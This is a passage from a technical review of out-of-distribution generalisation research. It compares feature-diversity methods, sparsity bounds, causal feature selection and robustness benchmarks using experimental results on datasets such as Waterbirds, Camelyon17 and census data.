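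They tested both methods with a range of architectures and pretraining methods on Office-Home and on Waterbirds without exceptions. An oracle chose the better of the two models each time, so poor selection cannot explain the results. The best network beat the second-best by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy predicted performance poorly. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy was never the best choice, and the one with the third-highest failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

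Training more models did not close these gaps. The table shows the oracle's accuracy for the second-best networks on Waterbirds.

| Method | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

D-BAT trains its models in sequence, so adding a third leaves the first two unchanged. Its result stayed constant as models were added, which suggests that no later model beat the first two. Benoit and colleagues tried up to 64 heads with DivDis, and it got worse with many heads. These results weaken the idea that a large enough set will include the right model.

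The best architecture also depends on the unlabelled data. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Benoit and colleagues built one shortcut that suits a ResNet18 and another that suits an MLP, a simple network without convolutions. Both shortcuts always matched the correct label in training. In each set of unlabelled images, one shortcut never matched the correct label and the other matched it half the time.

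| Shortcut that is always wrong in the unlabelled data | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one that suits the MLP | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one that suits the ResNet18 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT worked when its first model's shortcut was always wrong in the unlabelled images, but otherwise its accuracy was close to chance. Someone choosing an architecture would need to know which shortcut it will learn and how well that shortcut works in the new data. The experiment covered only D-BAT, though Benoit and colleagues expect DivDis to have a similar problem.

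### Why the training distribution cannot settle the choice

Once there are several models, the obvious test is to compare them on held-out data from the training distribution. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a limit on what such a test can achieve. Suppose two processes could have produced the data. Within the training range, their outputs differ by a root-mean-square amount ε, and each of n observations has random noise with standard deviation σ. For any method of deciding between them, there is at least one process that it identifies correctly with probability no higher than

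Φ(√n·ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ε = 0.001, σ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this is 56%, barely better than a coin toss. The limit applies to cross-validation as much as to training loss. A million observations would raise it to almost 100%, so more data can help if the processes differ at all within the range. If they are identical there, as with the digit and vehicle in MNIST-CIFAR, the limit stays at 50% however much data there is.

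Data from just outside the range can be far more informative. If the two processes differ by 0.3 there and the noise is the same, four observations are enough to identify the right one 99.9% of the time.

The same paper trained networks on sin(x) between −π and π, where a polynomial of degree 9 is almost identical. A network that was given x had an error of 0.3% within that range and 156% between π and 3π. A network that was given sin x and cos x had an error of 0.3% in both. But if the polynomial had been the true function, the second network's error outside the range would have been 99.8%. Using sin x and cos x as inputs assumed that the function repeats, which the training data could not confirm.

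### Labels, human judgement and priors

The most direct way to choose between the heads is to label a few examples from the new distribution. DivDis uses labels for the images on which its heads disagree most. If two heads disagree on an image in a two-class task, exactly one of them is right. If the better head is right on 90% of such images, one label identifies it 90% of the time, and a majority of five labels does so 99% of the time. Labelling random images is less efficient, because images on which the heads agree do not help to choose between them.

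Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default and found that one was enough on MNIST-CIFAR. On the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA without exceptions, DivDis with four labels did better than two other methods with 128 labels, one that added the labelled images to ordinary training and one that used them to retrain the last layer. DivDis had an advantage, though, because it also used unlabelled images from the new distribution and the other two did not.

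The methods differ in how much outside information they need and when they need it:

| Method | Extra data for training the models | Information for choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty between models | None | Labels from the new distribution (oracle) |
| Gradient penalty between attention heads | None | Labelled validation set from the new distribution |
| D-BAT | Unlabelled images | Accuracy on a validation set |
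| DivDis | Unlabelled images | 16 labels by default, or a person's judgement |
| Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds | None | About 500 images with balanced groups |

In the tests with a perfect shortcut, D-BAT's validation set must have contained some information about the new distribution, because otherwise the two models would have had the same validation accuracy.

A person can sometimes choose between heads without new labels. Lee and colleagues' heat maps for one MNIST-CIFAR training image showed one head responding to the digit and the other to the vehicle. Anyone who knows that the vehicle matters can pick the second head. This is harder when the two features occupy the same pixels, as stain colour and cell shape do in Camelyon17.

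The remaining option is a prior, meaning an assumption made in advance about which features to trust. One such prior favours the model that uses the fewest features. Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, instead assume that spurious features are simple. Their method, CMID, first trains a deliberately simple model Mₛ, such as a linear classifier or a shallow network. It then trains the final model M to minimise

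average loss + λ·I(M; Mₛ | Y)

The penalty is the mutual information between the two models' predictions, conditional on the label Y. Without conditioning on Y, the penalty would discourage accuracy. In Coloured MNIST's training data, a model that uses shape and one that uses colour agree on about 68% of images, because both usually predict the label correctly. But among images with the same label, their errors are independent, so the penalty for the shape model is zero.

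Vasudeva and colleagues tested the assumption by training simple models to recognise each feature separately.

| Dataset | Simple model's accuracy on the spurious feature | Simple model's accuracy on the invariant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 100% (colour) | 86.6% (digit) |
| Waterbirds | 78.4% | 60.4% (bird) |
| CelebA | 88.3% (gender) | 84.3% (hair colour) |

The gap is smallest on CelebA, where CMID did relatively poorly. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.3%, below JTT's 81.1% but above ERM's 47.2%. On Coloured MNIST, CMID raised OOD accuracy from 16.4% to 68.9%. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 74.8%, above Group DRO's 69.9%, but lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 84.2%.

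CMID avoids choosing between finished models, but it still needs outside information. For the worst-group tests, Vasudeva and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose among trained models. The simple model also has to be simple enough to miss the invariant feature but complex enough to learn the spurious one. On Waterbirds, a shallow network worked better as the simple model than a linear model or a ResNet. If the invariant feature were the simpler one, the penalty would push the final model away from it.

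### Keeping several models at test time

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing between models by averaging. In test-time adaptation, a deployed model adjusts some of its parameters on unlabelled test images, usually to make its predictions more confident. The measure of confidence is entropy, which is low when the model gives most of the probability to one class. Shamsi and colleagues ran an existing adaptation method five times on blurred ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed.

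| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 5 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

Entropy could not have identified the best run. Choosing the lowest would have selected the second-worst.

The method adapts several copies of the model's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, and averages the copies' predictions. Extra penalties keep the copies different from one another. According to the paper, the most effective penalty acts on input gradients, though its printed formula has the wrong sign and would reward aligned gradients, contrary to the text. The reported gains over earlier methods were between 1% and 4%. Averaging alone accounted for part of these gains, raising a vision transformer's accuracy by 2.2% in the test with one image at a time.

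Averaging needs no labels, but a bad model can make the average less accurate than the good model alone. In the experiments by Pagliardini and colleagues, the average of two D-BAT models on Camelyon17 scored 91.9%, compared with 93.1% for the better of the two. With unlabelled images from a different hospital, the figures were 85.9% and 88.8%. On Office-Home, where no single shortcut dominates, the average outperformed the better model by 1.6 points with unlabelled data from the test distribution and by 2.8 points with other data.

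## The case for using fewer features

Any feature a model uses can change in a new distribution. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) argue in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that rules generalise to new distributions when they are sparse, meaning they depend on few features. In this section, feature diversity means the number of features a model uses.

Their first example is a network that learns to distinguish cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel is always red. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let p be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The rules x and x ⊕ p both fit every training photograph, because x ⊕ p equals x when the pixel is red. When the pixel is yellow, x ⊕ p gives the opposite answer, so it is wrong on every such photograph. A network can represent both rules about equally easily. Nobody expects a real network to fail this way,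 but classical learning theory cannot explain why it wouldn't, because the theory assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem in 1946. In the paper's version, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald anyone has examined fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green". Aaronson and colleagues prefer the rule that uses fewer features. The green rule depends only on the type of stone, while the grue rule also depends on the date. The same criterion favours x over x ⊕ p.

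Goodman replied to appeals to simplicity that people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) would need to mention the date to define "green", so for them the green rule would be the more complicated one. The number of features a rule uses therefore depends on which features one starts with. Aaronson and colleagues assume that experience comes already divided into distinguished features, such as sight and sound. They also extend their results to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, so that rotating the coordinates makes no difference. This extension suits neural networks, whose first layer mixes the inputs, but it does not answer Goodman, because redefining "green" as "grue" is not a rotation.

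### The sparsity theorem

Suppose there are n features, and that the true rule f and the learned rule h each depend on at most k of them. Write Feat(h) for the set of features that h depends on. The main theorem for sparse rules assumes that f determines every label, and requires

m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

random training examples, where C is a constant and d is the VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of the rules allowed on k features. With probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed rule h that fits all the training examples then has an error of at most ε on the test distribution. This holds for any test distribution in which the features in A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f) have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features can change in any way.

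The k log n term comes from not knowing which features matter. It grows slowly with the number of candidate features, n, doubling when n goes from a thousand to a million.

The proof has two steps:

1. Whether h and f disagree on an example depends only on the features in A. Those features have the same joint distribution in training and at test, so the probability of disagreement is also the same.
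2. A classical result from 1989 bounds that probability on the training distribution, given enough examples for the VC dimension. There are at most n^k ways to choose the features, and allowing all of them gives a VC dimension of at most 4d + 10k ln n.

Older theory bounded test error by how well a classifier could tell the training and test distributions apart. Such bounds are useless in the cat and dog example, because one pixel separates the distributions perfectly. The sparsity theorem still applies if k = 1, and this limit rules out x ⊕ p. If k = 2, x ⊕ p is allowed and fits the training data. But it depends on the pixel, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it once the pixel turns yellow.

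### When the shortcut is as sparse as the truth

Suppose the true rule is "answer x₁", and a second feature x₂ equals x₁ in every training example. The rule "answer x₂" also fits the data with one feature. For this rule, A contains both features, so the theorem's guarantee covers only test distributions in which x₂ still equals x₁. The same problem arises in MNIST-CIFAR, where a preference for fewer features does not determine whether a model uses the digit or the vehicle.

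A more general version of the theorem helps when the shortcut has exceptions. It allows the training and test distributions to differ on A, but requires more examples if combinations of features that are common in the test data were rare in training. Suppose x₂ disagrees with x₁ in 1% of training examples and 50% of test examples. Disagreement is then 50 times rarer in training, so the theorem requires at least 50 times as many examples. If x₂ never disagrees with x₁ in training, no number of examples is enough.

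Sparsity therefore protects a model against changes in features it ignores, whereas the majority-vote argument concerns changes in the features it uses. The number of features also does not determine how a model combines them. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are equal throughout training, the correct label is x₁, and x₂ reverses at test time.

| Rule | Features used | Training accuracy | Accuracy after x₂ reverses |
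|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| x₂ | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Majority of x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ | 3 | 100% | 0% |

The red-pixel and grue examples are good arguments against rules like the one in the last row, where a change in any one feature flips the answer, but not against a majority vote, whose answer stays the same if any one of its three features is reversed. Using x₁ alone would be just as good, but we can't tell from the training data that x₁ is the feature to choose.

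### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also tested sparsity on real data. They used 2024 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, training on 81,451 people in California and testing on 58,797 in Texas. They expanded 29 features into 711 columns, for example by giving each occupation its own column. They fitted logistic regressions with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and varied the strength of the penalty. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

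| Columns used (average of five runs) | Held-out Californians | Texans | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.45% | 81.72% | 0.73 |
| 24 | 85.55% | 84.75% | 0.80 |
| 102 | 87.54% | 86.81% | 0.73 |
| 449 | 87.73% | 86.24% | 1.49 |
| 604 | 87.72% | 85.42% | 2.30 |
| 672 | 87.67% | 82.89% | 4.78 |
| 702 | 87.63% | 77.29% | 10.34 |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 columns and then fell, while accuracy in California hardly changed, so someone with only Californian data would have seen little sign of the drop. But the model with the best score on held-out Californians used 449 columns, and its accuracy in Texas was only 0.6 points below the peak. Very sparse models also did badly in Texas, where the model with 8 columns was less accurate than the one with 672.

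The number of columns may not be the main cause of the fall, because weakening the penalty also lets the remaining weights grow. When the penalty became a thousand times weaker, the number of columns rose only from 604 to 702, but accuracy in Texas fell by 8 points. Aaronson and colleagues also measured how much each column's distribution differed between the states. The largest difference among the columns in use rose when the model used around 100 columns, roughly where accuracy in Texas peaked. They call this an association because they did not check the joint distribution that the theorem is about.

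### Using only the causes

Another way to use fewer features is to keep only the causes of the target. If the process by which those causes produce the target stays fixed, their relation to the target holds even when everything else changes. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to achieve the same stability without requiring the causes to be known.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) sets out the theoretical guarantee for models based on the direct causes of the target. Such a model has the lowest possible worst-case loss if the data include all the direct causes, and if new environments can change the features by any amount but not the process that produces the target.

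They also describe a medical case that shows why this might matter. Researchers trained a model on hospital records to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. In those records, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others, because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model that relied on this pattern could recommend sending asthmatic patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk of death. Testing the model on held-out records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem.

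*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a model of lung cancer risk is trained on an observational study and then applied to a clinical trial. An unconstrained model had lower error than a causally constrained one on the original distribution, but higher error when the correlations among the features changed.

However, a feature can be stable without being a cause. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom depends on skin tone, so its relation to the disease differs between the populations. If another symptom is unaffected, a model that uses it along with the causes is just as stable as one that uses only the causes, and could be more accurate.

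### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt tested the causal approach on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had a natural shift between the training and test data. To predict income, for example, they trained models on data from other regions of the United States and tested them on New England. They labelled a feature causal if it almost certainly influenced the target and it was hard to argue that the target influenced the feature. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those that plausibly influenced the target or for which causation might run both ways. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

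- Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, up to error bars, both on the original domains and on the new one.
- The drop in accuracy between domains was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome.
- Five tasks included features that the target itself influences, such as hours worked for unemployment. Adding these to the causal features improved accuracy on the new domain in all five.
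- IRM, V-REx and three other causal methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features, in the eight tasks where a comparison was possible.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features per task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Every subset that did so left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

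The causal sets were often very small, with 4 of 25 features for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality. In seven tasks, models that used them did little more than predict the most common label. Models that used the arguably causal features did better, and in 15 tasks their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models that used all features. The results are therefore strongest as evidence against strict causal selection.

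In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) object that many features labelled causal were not stable. In the income task, the relations of race and place of birth to the target changed considerably between domains, while those of many non-causal features hardly changed. They suggest that some labels were wrong or that unobserved variables affected both the features and the target. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results do not contradict the theory, and conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. Whichever explanation is right, someone who chose causal features from expert knowledge would have lost accuracy on these tasks.

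A synthetic example from Machlanski and colleagues shows when causal features do win. The target is

y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features, and the noise has variance 1. In training s = 1, and at test s can change. If x and r are independent and b·r has mean zero and variance v, a model that uses only x has an expected squared error of 1 + s²v, while one that uses everything has 1 + (1 − s)²v. With v = 1 and no change in s, the errors are 2 and 1. If s reverses to −1, they are 2 and 5. The two models are equally good at s = ½, so the causal model wins only after the other features have lost more than half their effect. Nastl and Hardt's own simulations agree. Causal features came out ahead only when the shift was strong and confined to features that the target influences.

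The size of the shift also affects how many labelled examples from the new domain are needed to choose reliably between candidate models. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that this number is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in the models' expected loss on the new domain. A difference of 0.001 takes about 100 times as many examples as a difference of 0.1. Large shifts tend to make the differences large, so causal knowledge is most useful when the domains differ greatly.

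### What removing a feature costs

Removing a feature that is known to be spurious can also lower accuracy, even if the feature adds no information. Khani and Liang give a minimal example in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. The target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many linear models fit this example, and Khani and Liang assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

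Without s, that model predicts 2z₁, with no weight on z₂. With s, it predicts z₁ + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 2. Substituting for s gives 2z₁ + αz₂, so using s in effect sets the weight on z₂ to α, even though the training data contain no information about that weight. The true weight is 2, so using s brings the model closer to the truth when α is between 0 and 4, and takes it further away when α is below 0 or above 4.

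Khani and Liang also trained small networks on 1,000 photographs from CelebA to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. Some networks also received a label indicating whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of images | With the earrings label | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
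| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Removing the earrings label lowered average accuracy by 1 point but raised accuracy in the worst group by 26 points. Average accuracy also fell by 0.6 points on a task with pairs of digits and by 1.1 points on one with toxic comments. These averages come from test data that resemble the training data, so they show how much accuracy is lost by removing a spurious feature that is still predictive. When the experimenters gave each photograph whichever earrings label did the most harm, the network that used the label scored 66.7%, while the network without it stayed at 82.5%. This experiment supports removing the feature when the concern is worst-group accuracy or a change in the relation between earrings and lipstick.

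Most of the loss in accuracy was also avoidable. Khani and Liang used the network that took the earrings label as an input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a second network on them without that input. The second network reached 83.2% accuracy on average and 58.7% in the worst group. On the digit task, the accuracy gap between using and removing the spurious feature also shrank with more training data.

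### When simple features are the safer ones

Some evidence counts against the assumption, often made in the case for broader features, that the features networks learn most easily are the most likely to fail. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for the activation functions that worked best on each task, since activation functions affect how strongly a network favours simple functions. On image tasks, the search produced activation functions almost identical to the standard ones, which suggests that the usual degree of simplicity bias is close to optimal there. On several other tasks, it found activation functions that favoured more complexity and performed better. However, these results concern the simplicity of the function a network computes, and a simple function can still use many features.

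Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, give a theoretical reason why simple features might be safer. They consider a target that is the sum of a function of a simple feature and a function of a complex one, plus noise. Ordinary training estimates the function of the simple feature more accurately from the same data, so a shift in that feature multiplies only a small error.

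Let R be the model's excess error on the training distribution, and R₁ the part that comes from the simple function. Let ν be the largest factor by which any combination of the two features becomes more common at test, and ν₂ the same factor for the complex feature alone. The standard bound on the excess test error is νR. Simchowitz and colleagues replace it with

2(νR₁ + ν₂R)

Suppose the simple feature shifts a lot and the complex one only a little, so that ν = 100 and ν₂ = 2. If R = 0.01 and R₁ = 0.0001, the standard bound is 1 and the new bound is 0.06.

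Simchowitz and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data, image benchmarks and imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy demonstrated actions. They used accuracy on ordinary test data as a guide to which features were simple, and found that networks were consistently more robust to shifts in simple features than to shifts in complex ones.

However, the theory does not cover the shortcuts that motivate feature diversity. It assumes that the best prediction for any pair of feature values stays the same after the shift. This assumption fails in Coloured MNIST, because the probability that a digit of a given shape and colour belongs to each class changes at test. The bound also requires ν to be finite, so every combination of features at test must have occurred in training, which is not true of MNIST-CIFAR, where a 0 is never paired with a truck in training.

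## What robustness benchmarks show about feature diversity

In this section, feature diversity means the number of features a model uses. Robustness benchmarks measure the accuracy of many models on data from a shifted distribution. Researchers did not build most of these shifts around a known spurious feature, so the results could show how often relying on too few features causes errors in practice. But accuracy alone is not enough to tell which features a model used. A network that does well on ImageNet-R may use shape as well as texture, or it may just be a better classifier overall.

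### Accuracy on the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated these two explanations by controlling for ordinary accuracy. They tested 204 ImageNet models. Among those trained in the standard way, accuracy on ordinary photographs almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats this prediction:

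ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline β(x) is the acc₂ expected of a standard model whose acc₁ is x. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a straight line to the log odds of the two accuracies.

Their example compares a model that scores 80% on the ordinary set and 75% on the shifted set with one that scores 90% and 76%. If the shift halves a standard model's odds of being right, a standard model with 80% accuracy goes from odds of 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, or 66.7%, and one with 90% accuracy goes from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Effective robustness, ρ, is the difference between a model's score on the shifted set and this expected score. It is +8.3 points for the 80% model and −5.8 points for the 90% model, although the 90% model is slightly more accurate after the shift.

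The majority-vote argument predicts positive effective robustness, because using more features can raise accuracy after a shift without changing ID accuracy. If every model lay on the line relating ID accuracy to accuracy after a shift, using more features could help only by raising ID accuracy.

*Accuracy on the Line* extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and several other datasets. The R² values below measure how closely the models followed a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

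| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |
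| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with random noise | – | 0.44 |

In a plot of accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 against accuracy on CIFAR-10, older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer or on more CIFAR-10 images moved a model along the line but not off it.

The same paper gives a simple theory of how such a line can arise. Each class is a cloud of points in many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the class averages by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and also moves the averages in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

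Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With α/γ = 0.7, an ID accuracy of 90% gives an OOD accuracy of about 81.5%, whether the classifier uses one feature or a thousand. The number of features makes no difference because the shift weakens them all in the same proportion, and a random direction in a high-dimensional space barely affects any one classifier. The relation can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A shift that reverses a shortcut is closer to this case, because it affects a feature that training favours.

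Few methods raised models far above the line that predicts accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on the original test set. Taori and colleagues tested 86 models trained with robustness techniques and found little or no effective robustness on most newly collected photographs. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets, but even the best of those models gained only one or two percentage points, and a network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the line. In experiments by Abe and colleagues, ensembles of ordinary networks also stayed close to the line.

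Effective robustness can also be high when a training method lowers accuracy on the shifted data. On a test that compares neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50s on the same test by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a method changes a given model's accuracy on the shifted data.

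### What a straight line can hide

A spurious feature can lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy without changing the fact that it rises linearly with in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Suppose a misleading background makes every model fail on 20% of the shifted images, and each model keeps its ID accuracy on the rest. OOD accuracy is then 0.8 times ID accuracy, so a model with 80% ID accuracy scores 64% OOD, and a model with 90% scores 72%. All the models lie on a straight line, although the background lowers the accuracy of these two by 16 and 18 points. A plot of OOD against ID accuracy can show this loss only if it includes a model that ignores the background.

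Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared four vision transformers that differed in their use of features. The models had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy on Waterbirds, between 96.5% and 97.0%, but their out-of-distribution accuracies differed by up to 4.6 points. Most of this gain in out-of-distribution accuracy came from keeping a single attention head, so the result is stronger evidence for selecting the right features than for using many.

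### Datasets where the two accuracies trade off

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer for one to ten epochs. Among classifiers built on the same network, higher accuracy at the training hospitals usually went with lower accuracy at the new one.

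This trend was hard to see because ID accuracy varied so little. Teney and colleagues therefore also trained sets of 24 last layers using the penalty on aligned gradients introduced in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell, so the classifier with the highest ID accuracy was not the most accurate there.

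Earlier studies could easily have missed the downward trends. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, using only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs, the trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. *Accuracy on the Line* had found similar scatter on Camelyon17, where models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse trends, of varying strength, in four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds, ID and OOD accuracy peaked at different training epochs, and the same trade-off appeared between training methods. These experiments used standard methods, so the gradient penalty did not cause the trade-off.

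Their theorem shows how adding a feature can cause the trade-off. For example, let the target be y = x + ε, where x and ε each have variance 1, and let the spurious feature be s = y + η, where η has variance 1 in training. The best model that uses only x has an expected squared error of 1. The best model that uses both features predicts (x + s)/2 and has an error of 0.5. If the variance of η rises to 9 in a new environment, the two-feature model's error rises to 2.5, while the x-only model's error stays at 1.

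A downward trend is therefore good evidence that ID accuracy does not determine OOD accuracy, but it is not good evidence that models should use more features. In this example, the model with fewer features does better after the shift. On Camelyon17, the gradient penalty produced some classifiers that did better at the new hospital, but finding them required data from that hospital.

### Benchmarks that may not test for spurious features

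Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together along a line do not test for reliance on spurious features. Researchers usually interpret the line as evidence that these features rarely matter in practice. But if a shift makes a spurious feature harmful, models that rely on it more should do better in-distribution and worse out-of-distribution, which would break the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals this reliance, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still showed the line, so they call these datasets misspecified for testing reliance on spurious features.

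Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs that learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The model could appear accurate on a test set full of treated patients, yet miss the condition in untreated patients.

However, the absence of a line does not prove that a benchmark tests for spurious features. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear fit. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, which suggests that the fit was weak because of the noise's covariance, not because some shortcut's relation to the label had changed.

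In a later paper with different co-authors, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for failures within benchmarks where the line does hold. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training data.
2. Record which of the shifted examples each model classifies correctly.
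3. Search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, which means models with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse on them.

| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest such subset | Share |
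|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the full set of chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86. On the subset of 55,000, it was −0.60.

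The separate models in step 4 matter because a search for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the difficulty of the examples alone did not explain the negative correlations. When the models in steps 3 and 4 came from different architecture families, the correlation changed in strength but the conclusions held.

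Labelling errors could still explain some of the smaller subsets. In a two-class task, a perfect model would score 0% on mislabelled examples and random guessing would score about 50%, so better models appear to do worse on these examples. Labelling errors are a less plausible explanation for a subset that makes up most of a large X-ray dataset. The method does not identify the features responsible, and the experiments did not test whether models that use more features do better on these subsets.

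### DomainBed and the choice of model

Comparisons between training methods can also be unfair, because researchers may tune one method more carefully than another. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight alternatives on seven datasets under the same conditions. This comparison, the first release of DomainBed, involved training 45,900 networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art, and on four datasets it beat the best published averages they found.

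| Dataset | Best earlier result | Tuned ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The table exaggerates ERM's strength as a training method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50s on the photographic datasets, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used the smaller ResNet-18. The comparison of all nine methods in the same setting is fairer.

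Most of the eight alternatives, including IRM, try to make features or classifiers agree across domains, and none aims to make a model use more features. The results are therefore stronger evidence against replacing ERM with OOD objectives than against broadening the features. In later work on similar datasets, Addepalli and colleagues' reconstruction penalty and Zhang and Bottou's very large dropout each modestly improved on ordinary training, without training on labelled data from the test domain.

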